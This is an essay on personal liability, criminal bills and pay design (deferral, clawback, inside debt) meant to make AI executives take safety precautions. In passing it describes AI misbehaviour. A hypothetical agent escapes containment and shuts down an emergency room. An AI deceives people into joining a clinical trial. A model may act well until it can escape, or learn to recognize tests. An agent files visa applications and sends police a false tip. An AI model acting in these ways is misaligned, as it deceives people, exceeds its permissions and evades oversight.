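| Knowledge | What its employees knew; some courts add together what different employees knew | What she knew, or should have known if the offence allows that |
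| Punishment | Fines and court supervision | Fines and prison |

Suppose a developer's testers report that a new model can break into hospital networks. The head of infrastructure knows that the training environment has a security gap, but hasn't read the report. The head of research has read the report and approves a long training run without asking about the environment. The agents escape and shut down an emergency room.

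The company had both pieces of information, so the case against it is strong. The head of research is also at risk of conviction, because she knew what the model could do and went ahead without checking the safeguards. The chief executive is harder to convict. She could not easily deny having reason to know that the model could hack, because frontier developers routinely test their models for this and publish the results. But she would say that she had delegated containment to capable people and that nobody had told her about the gap. The prosecutor would have to show that the failure to install reasonable safeguards was hers and not just the company's.

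Congress has made that easier in other laws. The Clean Water Act includes "any responsible corporate officer" among the people whom its criminal penalties cover. The Supreme Court's *Dotterweich* and *Park* rulings against executives rested on a food and drug law that required no proof of knowledge. The penalty for such a conviction can be small. The defendant in *Park* ran a national supermarket chain that had rats in a warehouse, and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts. MeriTalk's account of the Hawley-Murphy bill mentions no clause that would make an executive guilty because of her position. The head of an AI company could therefore face prison under the bill if she had personally ignored a known danger, but the threat appears much less automatic than Murphy's statement suggests.

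The phrase "had reason to know" makes ignorance a poor defence, because it covers what an executive should have known as well as what she knew. Hawley had earlier talked about charging companies when they *know* that their agents are capable of crimes. Under that standard, a developer could protect itself by not testing a model for hacking, and an executive could protect herself by asking her staff not to send her the results. But under the broader wording, people could go to prison for something close to carelessness. Keith reports that participants in the October panel warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law, though recklessness is enough under some statutes.

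A company can reimburse an executive for legal costs, and in some circumstances for a fine, but it can't take her place in prison. Prison would also affect a founder with $20 billion at least as much as a manager with $2 million. The bill's threat to individuals is therefore potentially serious even if convictions are rare.

The bill has made little visible progress. Dickinson Wright was still writing "if it passes" on 9 November 2026. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, held the day before he announced the bill, ended without agreement on next steps. Altman declined an invitation to appear at the hearing. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

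### A bill that punishes the building of a model

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would allow prison sentences before any harm occurs. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules for it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for any person who tries to violate or get around the pause or the ban. A company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

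This threat reaches much further down a company than the Hawley-Murphy bill does. "Any person" could include a chief executive who orders a forbidden training run, the engineer who starts it, and perhaps the researcher who designed it. It also avoids the problem that a catastrophe could be too large for anyone to pay for, because the offence is complete before any catastrophe happens.

In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer could start a training run believing it was legal and end up with a banned system. Whether she had committed a crime would depend on what the law required her to have known, which they do not specify in the summary. A court might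 well find the offence too vague to enforce unless the new agency defined it with measurable limits.

Some of the people whom the bill could send to prison support it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. A researcher who thinks the race is dangerous but would lose her job by refusing to take part could benefit from a law that stops her colleagues and competitors at the same time. The bill has very little chance of passing in the current Congress.

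Other recent federal proposals apply to companies rather than individuals. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the government shut down dangerous systems and fine AI firms that violate it up to $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. That daily maximum is 20 times SB 53's maximum for an entire violation. Anthropic has lobbied for a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes no penalty for individuals.

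### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to making AI executives personally accountable for safety. Early drafts of SB 1047, the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53, would have required developers of the largest models to certify their compliance with its safety rules every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury.

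Perjury in California means wilfully stating something important that one knows to be false, and it carries two to four years in prison. A prosecutor would have had to show that the officer signed a false statement and knew it was false, so an officer who made a mistake in good faith would not have committed a crime. The prosecutor would not have had to show that a disaster had happened or who caused it.

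Some investors and start-up founders exaggerated the bill's criminal penalty, claiming that developers would go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called that false, but in August 2024 he accepted amendments that replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. A senior officer would still have had to sign a statement of compliance, but a lie in it could no longer lead to a perjury charge. The amendments also removed a proposed state agency and softened the safety standard, as Wiener tried to reduce the industry's opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

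The clause would have solved a problem that the Hawley-Murphy bill leaves open. In the hospital example, the prosecutor struggles to connect the chief executive to a gap that somebody else knew about. An executive who must sign a statement about containment has a strong reason to ask about gaps before she signs, and her questions leave a record. She can still rely on whatever her staff tell her, but they have to tell her something specific.

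Financial law has used this method since 2002, with mixed results. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its accounts, and a knowingly false certificate can bring 10 years in prison, or 20 if it is wilful. The first chief executive to stand trial under this provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. It is hard to prove that a chief executive knew about a fraud, even when subordinates admit their part in it. Proving that a certificate was knowingly false would have been harder still under SB 1047, because people can more easily disagree in good faith about whether safety precautions are "reasonable" than about whether a revenue figure is false.

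SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and it fines the company for violations. It contains neither the perjury clause nor the signature requirement.

### What companies have promised

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing pay. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

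Under that chapter, signatories agree to divide responsibility for severe risks inside the company. Someone on the management body, such as the head of research or of product, must be responsible for managing the risks that arise from the company's activities. Another senior person, who must not also be in charge of research or product development, monitors how the company manages those risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees them, and internal or external auditors check the work. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

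This somewhat resembles the UK's senior managers regime for banks, since a regulator could ask who was responsible for a particular risk and get a name. But the Commission cannot fine that person, so if she neglects the risk, her employer decides what consequences she faces.

The chapter also asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". One example is discouraging excessive risk-taking and encouraging unbiased assessment by setting suitable incentives and giving risk staff enough independence. Others include anonymous surveys on whether employees feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who do. A company could satisfy the incentive example by paying its evaluators in cash, or by deferring an executive's bonus until a model has run safely for several years. It could also do much less, because the code lists these examples as signs of a good culture and doesn't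 require any particular pay scheme.

American companies promised less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Roll Call quotes a passage that makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely. None of the accord's reported terms gives the executives who signed it a personal duty or affects their pay.

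Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reports. Signing publicly may still matter a little, though far less than a penalty would. An executive who ignored her own auditor after signing would look worse to a jury or a congressional committee, and a plaintiff could use the accord as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable.

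### Essays on liability and pay

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for personal liability in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He treats building an AI system that is highly capable, general and autonomous as an abnormally dangerous activity, like handling explosives. The companies responsible would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weaker or narrower systems, or of ones they could show to be safe, would face ordinary liability rules.

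Aguirre's proposal is gentler on individuals than his own organisation's model bill, which would make the people who manage a developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under the model bill, an executive could lose her house over an accident that she did everything reasonable to prevent, so a careful person might refuse the job and leave it to someone less worried. Aguirre's proposal would protect an executive who behaves well, but it would be a weaker deterrent, because a plaintiff would have to prove extreme carelessness by a person who could probably point to advice, meetings and delegated tasks in her defence.

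In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl pointed out that even the staff who help decide whether a model is safe to release hold company stock, which would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models. He proposed that companies remove this conflict of interest by paying these staff in cash instead.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the stake has a benefit, because an evaluator's public warning about a model is more credible if she loses money by giving it. Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings about OpenAI arguably carried more weight because he had been willing to give up most of his family's wealth.

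Both points can be right, but they have opposing effects, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash warn about 90 percent of the dangerous models and mistakenly warn about 10 percent of the safe ones. Evaluators paid in stock need to be much surer before they speak, so they warn about only 50 percent of the dangerous models and 1 percent of the safe ones.

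| | Paid in cash | Paid in stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after a warning | 90 percent | 98 percent |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after no warning | 10 percent | 34 percent |
| Dangerous models that get no warning | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |

Greenblatt is right that a warning from someone with stock is more convincing. But the stock-paid evaluators miss five times as many dangerous models, so their silence is much less reassuring. Since a company mostly uses evaluators to find out whether it can go ahead with a release, Scholl's argument is stronger for routine safety decisions. Greenblatt's point carries more weight when a warning has to persuade sceptical outsiders, though even then an evaluator on a cash salary could back her warning by resigning and giving up her salary.

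Paying evaluators in cash would not fix the incentives of the people who receive their reports. A head of research with $50 million in stock can overrule an evaluator who has none. Cash pay would also reduce evaluators' personal exposure, because without stock they lose less if the company collapses after a disaster. Scholl's remedy therefore suits people whose main job is to report risks truthfully much better than it suits people who decide whether to take those risks.

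The tools used on bankers would be the obvious ones to try on those decision-makers, but very few proposals would apply malus, clawback after a safety failure, long deferral of pay or a full senior managers regime to AI developers, and hardly any are worked out in detail. The bills in Congress rely on fines, lawsuits and prison, according to their sponsors.

American politics may explain part of the gap, because the United States has struggled to impose such rules even on banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to write rules against pay that encourages excessive risk at large financial firms. Their 2016 draft would have made the biggest firms defer 60 percent of senior executives' bonuses for four years and allow clawback for seven years after payment. The regulators never finalized it. Several proposed it again in 2024 but did not finalize it then either.

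## How large a personal penalty would have to be

Rules like the abandoned American one set the penalty as a share of pay, so its size doesn't depend on how much harm the person could do. Economists instead base the penalty on the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of cases where the harm is larger than everything the injurer owns. In its simplest example, a man with $30,000 might cause a $100,000 accident. A court can take only the $30,000, so he has no more reason to avoid this accident than one that does $30,000 of damage.

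In Shavell's model, a person chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs him. More care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar of care helps less than the one before. If an accident does harm H, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H. A person who owns only W, and who cares about his average outcome, minimizes x + p(x) × W instead. He therefore takes too little care if W is smaller than H, and none at all if W is small enough.

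A person whose possible loss is capped may also do things he should not do at all. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can never lose more than the $100 million. An executive at an AI developer could similarly skip a safety test or start a project that is too dangerous to pursue.

### A trillion-dollar harm and a billion-dollar one

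Shavell assumes that the injurer is always held liable for the accident, but a real executive might escape the penalty because nobody can prove which decision was hers, or because her company reimburses her. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers treated being unable to pay and escaping the penalty as one problem, and they argue for separating them. The distinction matters in practice because better investigators can catch more people but can't increase the amount those people are able to pay.

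Let W be the wealth an executive could lose, q the chance that she loses it after a catastrophe, H the harm, and d the amount by which a precaution cuts the probability of the catastrophe. As in the earlier comparison, the precaution saves society d × H on average but saves her only d × q × W.

Suppose she has $250 million, the chance of a penalty is one in two, and the precaution cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

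| Harm | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the executive | Wealth at risk needed to price the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $125,000 | $2 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $125,000 | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $125,000 | $2 trillion |

For the trillion-dollar harm, the precaution is worth 8,000 times as much to society as to her. Because she has an even chance of escaping the penalty, she would have to face one of $2 trillion of her own money, twice the harm, for her expected loss to equal the harm. For a billion-dollar harm, close to the SB 53 threshold, the ratio falls to 8 and the penalty needed falls to $2 billion. A founder with $20 billion could pay that in full, so for the richest people in the industry, a penalty can make the precaution worth as much to them as to society when the harm is about that size.

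A precaution worth $125,000 to her is worth taking only if it costs her less than that. Suppose her fortune is mostly company shares and each month of delay costs the company 1 percent of its value. A month's delay would then cost her $2.5 million, so she would accept a delay of about a day and a half. A founder with $20 billion would accept about the same delay, because the precaution is worth $10 million to him and a month's delay would cost him $200 million.

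A legal penalty may also add less than these figures suggest. If the catastrophe wiped out the company's shares, the executive would lose that money even without a new law. The penalty would mainly affect her other assets, such as money from shares she has already sold.

Most people would mind losing everything far more than its dollar value would suggest, so suppose the executive treats ruin as ten times worse than the money lost. The precaution is then worth $1.25 million to her, which is still only half the cost of a month's delay and one eight-hundredth of what the precaution is worth to society.

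Shavell shows that limited wealth weakens incentives less under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care, than under strict liability. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent without a precaution and 0.9 percent with it. Under strict liability, taking the precaution cuts the executive's expected penalty from $1.25 million to $1.125 million. Under negligence it cuts the penalty to zero, so the precaution is worth ten times as much to her, enough to offset about 15 days of delay. But somebody has to define proper care in advance. An AI executive could follow every accepted practice and still release a model that is far too dangerous, and a negligence rule would give her no reason to do more.

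Insurance is the usual solution when people have too little wealth to pay for the harm they cause, because the insurer can pay and charges more for a bigger risk. Few people would voluntarily buy enough. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay. Governments can require people to have insurance or a minimum amount of assets before they take part in a dangerous activity. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such rules can also exclude people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part; a minimum of $2 trillion would exclude everyone.

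Compulsory cover of $10 billion would, in theory, create a stronger incentive. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that used up the whole policy, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. A precaution that cut the chance to 0.9 percent would save $10 million a year, 80 times the $125,000. However, the premiums would use up the executive's money in two and a half years, so her employer would have to pay them, and the incentive would pass back to the company. The insurer would also need to see how careful she was. If it couldn't, insurance would make her less careful, according to Shavell's model.

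### When nobody is left to collect

If a catastrophe kills everyone, q is zero, and so is d × q × W, however large W is. Weil also notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction, and that nobody could sue after a smaller catastrophe that stopped the courts from working. Because a bigger scandal brings a bigger investigation, the chance of a penalty probably rises with the size of a disaster at first, but it must start to fall at some point.

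The executive would also die in an extinction, so she has some reason for caution even without a legal penalty. In AXRP's interview, Weil agrees that developers have this reason but says their own deaths would not weigh on them as heavily as the loss of eight billion people and all future civilization would. US regulators value a life at about $10 million in weighing safety rules. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person alive and $80 trillion to everyone together. A rich executive might pay a hundred times as much as the average person for her own safety, but that would still be only $1 million.

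Prison can deter an executive beyond the loss of all her money, because she would still have her freedom to lose. Suppose she considers a 20-year sentence as bad as losing $5 billion, 20 times her fortune, and her chance of conviction is one in five, since criminal charges are harder to prove. The threat of prison then makes the precaution worth $1 million to her, which is eight times as much as the threat to her money did and enough to pay for 12 days of delay.

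But prison terms also have a ceiling, so the threat stops growing long before the harm does. A court that gives 20 years for a billion-dollar disaster can't give 20,000 years for a trillion-dollar one. Prison also requires working courts, so it adds no deterrent in the case of extinction. The threat is more effective when the crime is complete before any catastrophe, as it would have been under SB 1047's perjury clause.

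### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse, courts should make the developer pay punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages for releasing a system that deceives people to get its work done, since a more capable system with the same flaw might do something far worse.

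The extra damages would equal the expected harm from the larger risk. In the interview, Weil imagines a system that poses two risks: a 0.01 percent chance of causing a million deaths, and a 0.0001 percent chance of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, the total is $81 billion, while he says the largest insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. If the damages for one near miss had to cover the full amount, the award could be too large to collect.

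Weil would spread the bill for a catastrophe over the near misses expected per catastrophe, so his plan depends on how common near misses are. Punitive damages can deal with harms up to the largest insurable loss multiplied by that number of near misses. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and $100 billion with 10. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also wanted AI developers to be strictly liable for events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, but with a cap on what they pay. He thought a cap far above $200 billion would mostly lead companies to do less AI work, without making them more careful in the work they did.

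The same idea can apply to an executive's pay, where it avoids some legal obstacles. Weil says that under current US law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to the ordinary damages. A lawsuit also needs a victim willing to sue, and Hugging Face was not. An employer and an executive could instead agree in advance that she will lose deferred shares if a model escapes its test environment, even if no one is hurt.

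Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 8 percent, and an executive has a 90 percent chance of losing $50 million in deferred pay if a near miss occurs. The precaution is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $900,000 a year, to her. If she is the executive with $250 million in the earlier example, that offsets her loss from almost 11 days of delay.

To compare a penalty for near misses with one for catastrophes, suppose there are 100 near misses for every trillion-dollar catastrophe and the precaution reduces the chance of both by a fifth. The yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent, which is worth $200 million to society. If the penalty is to take all $250 million after a catastrophe, with a 50 percent chance of success, the precaution is worth only $25,000 to her. The near-miss penalty makes it worth $900,000 to her, 36 times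 as much, while putting a fifth as much money at stake.

It is still far too small to price the risk, because $900,000 is about 1/220 of $200 million. With $50 million at stake, closing the gap would take about 22,000 near misses for every catastrophe. Near-miss penalties therefore work worst for the most dangerous technologies, those that give only a few warnings before a disaster.

### What a near-miss penalty would reward

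All of this assumes that the same weaknesses cause near misses and catastrophes. Weil would impose most of the punitive damages in cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is sensible, but a court or pay committee would have to judge how the two are connected, and nobody has measured that connection for AI.

Older industries give some reason to worry that a near-miss clause would count the wrong events. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken falling injury rates at its US refineries as a sign that the plants were safe. Those rates reflected accidents such as slips and falls, and were little guide to whether a tower of fuel would overflow. A near-miss clause for AI would have to count events such as escapes from test environments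 and attempts to disable monitoring, rather than every embarrassing chatbot answer.

AI poses a difficulty that refineries do not. Weil points out that a more capable system might behave well until it had a real chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce no near misses, so the executive in charge would keep all her pay until the catastrophe. The penalty could even make matters worse. If her staff trained a model until it stopped misbehaving in tests, they might have made it safer or merely better at recognizing tests, and she would save the same $900,000 either way. Weil accepts that if warnings are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

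Executives could also hide near misses. With a 10 percent yearly chance of a near miss and a 90 percent chance of being penalized for it, the executive's expected penalty is $4.5 million a year. If she could cut the chance of being penalized to 30 percent by keeping poor records and asking few questions, her expected penalty would fall to $1.5 million. She would save $3 million a year, more than three times what she would save by preventing near misses.

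A company can miss incidents even when nobody is hiding them. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal AI agents tried to fill out State Department visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents while searching old logs. The White House then ordered AI companies to disclose any such incidents they knew of. But companies have to search for incidents before they can disclose them, and an executive who would lose $50 million over what a search found would have a good reason not to pay for one.

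Punishing concealment more heavily than the near miss itself gives executives a reason to report, but it limits how large the near-miss penalty can be. Suppose 30 percent of hidden near misses eventually come out, and an executive caught hiding one loses the whole $50 million. Hiding then costs her $15 million on average, so she will report a near miss only if reporting costs her less than that. With the penalty held below $15 million, the precaution is worth at most $300,000 a year to her instead of $900,000. If 80 percent of hidden near misses came out, the penalty for a reported one could rise to almost $40 million, and the precaution could be worth nearly $800,000 a year. Having outside inspectors search the logs may therefore improve this scheme more than increasing the sum at stake.

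### Optimists and people in a race

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that limited wealth may not be the main reason developers take too little care, the opposite of what he argued in his 2024 paper. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. Trout has an interest in the subject, because he works for a company that insures AI and his article recommends compulsory insurance. But limited wealth is the textbook argument for compulsory insurance, and he says he was surprised to find it so weak here.

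Trout thinks competition and optimism do more of the harm. A start-up that is losing money quickly may fail if it falls behind its rivals, a much more immediate danger than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. He draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident takes even less care than its limited wealth would predict. Optimism matters because the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which a bidder wins an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth.

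Trout's conclusion applies to companies and to harms of around $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. In 2025 he thought a bill that size could bankrupt several of the start-ups. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion then and is worth $1.5 trillion now, so his argument has become stronger for the largest developers. It applies much less to a person facing a trillion-dollar harm, because she could not pay for it even if she judged the risk perfectly.

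His point about optimism does apply to individuals, and it means the penalty would have to be even larger. An executive acts on her own estimate of d. If she thinks the precaution does a hundredth as much good as it really does, the $125,000 falls to $1,250, and pricing the trillion-dollar risk would take a penalty of $200 trillion. If she thinks there is no risk, no penalty will change her decision.

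Few leaders of AI companies claim the risk is zero. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A leader can agree with the statement and still think the danger comes from another company's model. Such a leader would expect no penalty for their own releases, and might believe that delaying them makes the world less safe by letting a careless rival get ahead.

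Penalties for near misses can partly counter optimism. Trout notes that people learn quickly about frequent risks and slowly about rare ones. An executive who dismisses a trillion-dollar catastrophe will find it harder to dismiss a 10 percent chance of an escaped agent this year, especially if a colleague lost her deferred shares over one last year. Competitive pressure is harder to offset. If falling behind a rival costs the company 10 percent of its value a month instead of 1 percent, the $900,000 covers the loss from about one day of delay.

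## When a penalty should fall, and on whom

An executive can lose deferred pay over a near miss only if the near miss is discovered before the money is paid out. A longer deferral leaves more time to discover bad decisions, but it also makes the money worth less to her. If she discounts the future at 15 percent a year, a dollar paid in eight years is worth about 33 cents to her today.

Suppose a head of research is preparing a model for release. A precaution that costs her $100,000 in effort and delayed share gains would cut the chance of a serious flaw from 20 percent to 10 percent. Thirty percent of such flaws surface within a year, 90 percent within four years and all within eight. Her employer can't see whether she takes the precaution, so it offers a bonus that it pays only if no flaw has surfaced by the payment date. The employer discounts at 5 percent a year, a lower rate than hers.

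| Bonus paid after | Flaws that have surfaced | Smallest bonus that gets her to take the precaution | Expected cost to the employer today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 30 percent | $3.83 million | $3.54 million |
| 4 years | 90 percent | $1.94 million | $1.45 million |
| 8 years | 100 percent | $3.06 million | $1.86 million |

The four-year bonus costs the least of the three. The one-year bonus has to be large because she would nearly always collect it even if she had been careless. The eight-year bonus has to be larger than the four-year one because little new evidence arrives after the fourth year, and the longer wait makes the bonus worth less to her, which outweighs the benefit of that evidence.

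### Why a longer delay can mean less care

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) analyzes what happens when a regulator forces an employer to defer pay for longer than it would choose to. In the model, a bank manager chooses once how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort lowers the chance of failure at every later date. Shareholders cannot see the effort and learn about it only gradually, as the bank survives. They want some effort, but less than is best for society, because they expect taxpayers to cover part of the loss if the bank fails. The same reasoning applies when the loss falls on other outsiders, such as the victims of an AI accident.

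Without regulation, a bank's shareholders promise the manager a bonus that she gets only if the bank survives to a chosen date. If she has no strong offers elsewhere, they choose the date t that maximizes e^(−Δt) × I(t), where Δ is how much faster she discounts the future than they do and I(t) is how strongly survival to date t indicates careful work. If the failure rate is constant, I(t) is proportional to t and the best date for shareholders is 1/Δ. That is ten years if the gap in discount rates is 10 percentage points, and four years if it is 25.

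When a regulator sets a minimum delay for bonuses, shareholders redesign the contract, so a later bonus does not necessarily make the manager more careful. Shareholders can still buy any level of care by changing the size of the bonus or the salary, but their choice depends on which levels the delay has made more expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the rule as a tax on shareholders. It raises care if it adds more to the cost of low care than to the cost of high care.

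A long delay reduces care. In the example, a rule requiring eight years would raise the price of the precaution from $1.45 million to $1.86 million. An employer that valued the precaution at $1.6 million would pay for it without the rule but not with it. A manager needs no bonus to be careless, so the rule would not make carelessness more expensive for the employer. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that a long enough delay always reduces care in their model, regardless of how the evidence arrives or what other jobs the manager could get.

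A moderate minimum delay in pay reliably helps in one case, when the manager has good offers elsewhere. If she could earn $3 million at a rival, her employer has to give her a package worth about $3 million to her, however careful it wants her to be. It can get more care from the same package only by paying it later. If flaws surface as in the table, paying the whole package after four years instead of one raises the expected cost of carelessness to her from about $93,000 to about $297,000. An employer that accepts little care would pay early, while one that wants more would already pay late. A slightly longer minimum delay therefore makes low care more expensive for the employer without changing the cost of high care.

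AI developers compete hard for senior researchers, so they probably fit this favourable case better than most industries. But if a rule also covered a developer's rivals, their job offers would become less attractive too, and Hoffmann and colleagues only sketch what would happen then.

When the manager lacks good offers, the effect of a small delay on care depends on how evidence arrives over time. In one family of failure patterns that Hoffmann and colleagues analyze, the delay raises care if each further year without a failure reveals more than the year before, lowers it if each year reveals less, and has no effect if each reveals the same amount.

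A compulsory clawback changes nothing in this model, because shareholders already cancel the bonus if the bank fails. When the required delay is long and the manager has other offers, shareholders also move part of her pay into salary, which a clawback of bonuses doesn't cover. UK regulators have considered a clawback that also covers salary, which would close this loophole.

This is hard for a regulator, who would have to know how fast evidence arrives and what offers each manager has. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives will backfire for at least some of them. They also point out that pay rules treat a symptom of shareholders' incentives. Making shareholders bear more of the loss, as bank capital requirements do, changes the incentives themselves.

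### Undoing a clawback with a steeper bonus

Employers can also keep the clawback and change the shape of the bonus. *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail* (Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2016) gives an example in which a bank chooses between a risky project and a safe one. The risky project makes the bank worth 100 today but has a one in ten chance of ruining it later, while the safe one makes it worth 90. Part of the risky project's value comes from losses that taxpayers would bear, so society wants the bank to choose it only if it is worth at least 10 more than the safe one.

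Suppose the executive's pay rises in proportion to the bank's value, reaching $1 million at a value of 100, and she must return all of it if the bank fails. The risky project then pays her $900,000 on average, the same as a safe project worth 90. With the clawback, she therefore prefers the safe project when it is worth more than 90, as society does, at least for projects of this size.

Now the shareholders make her pay rise with the cube of the bank's value, still reaching $1 million at 100. The risky project is still worth $900,000 to her, but a safe project worth 95 now pays her $857,000, so she takes the risky one even though society would much prefer the safe one. Any exponent above about 2.05 has this effect, and higher exponents bring her choice closer to what shareholders want. The new scheme doesn't have to cost them more on average, because they can scale the bonus down.

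Stock options produce this kind of curve, since they pay nothing below a set price and rise quickly above it. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) add that a cap on bonuses doesn't solve the problem, because a bank can set a high return target for the maximum bonus. Promotions can have the same effect. An AI developer that gave its top posts to whoever shipped the leading model would reward risk even if every bonus contract had a strict clawback.

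In theory, a regulator could limit how steeply pay rises with the company's value. In the example, a 10-point rise in the bank's value could increase pay by no more than about 11 percent. But the regulator would need to see what each executive would earn at every possible value of the company, and could hardly regulate promotions this way.

Clawback can also make people too cautious. If the risky project were worth 200 and the safe one 185, the risky one would be better for society. An executive on straight-line pay would compare 180 with 185 and choose the safe one, because the amount she could lose grows with her pay. The equivalent for an AI developer would be withholding a model whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

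### Why shares reward gambling

A steep bonus adds to a problem that ordinary shares already have. Shares can't be worth less than zero, so when a company is close to bankruptcy, its owners gain if a gamble succeeds and lose almost nothing if it fails. Alex Edmans, a finance professor, argues in City A.M.'s *Pay bosses in debt* that a chief executive in this position may as well gamble, because she will probably be fired and her shares will be worthless whether the company's creditors recover 90 pence in the pound or 10.

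Edmans would pay executives partly in debt, which economists call inside debt. Company pensions and deferred pay often work this way, because the executive is owed a fixed sum and, if the company fails, has to claim it alongside the other unsecured creditors. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argue that this works better than a bonus paid for avoiding bankruptcy, because the debt's value also depends on what the company is worth in bankruptcy.

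Suppose an AI developer has $90 billion and already owes the victims of an accident $100 billion. If it shuts the model down now, they recover 90 cents on the dollar. If it keeps the model running, it has a 20 percent chance of earning another $30 billion, which would let it pay everyone in full. The other 80 percent of the time, the harm grows to $900 billion and victims recover 10 cents on the dollar.

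| What the chief executive holds | Expected value if she shuts the model down | Expected value if she keeps it running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent of the shares | $0 | $40 million |
| $100 million of inside debt | $90 million | $28 million |
| Both | $90 million | $68 million |

The executive keeps the model running if she holds only shares, but shuts it down if she also holds inside debt. Unlike shares, inside debt therefore gives her a reason to limit the damage from an accident that has already bankrupted the company.

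The right mixture of shares and debt depends on the manager's job. InvestSMART, an investment site, explains that in the Edmans and Liu model a manager who only chooses between projects should hold equal proportions of the company's shares and bonds, such as 2 percent of each. But managers also have to work hard, and shares usually motivate effort better, so Edmans suggests that a company financed with 60 percent equity and 40 percent debt might pay its chief executive 80 percent in equity and 20 percent in debt. The model also predicts less inside debt in growing companies, such as AI developers.

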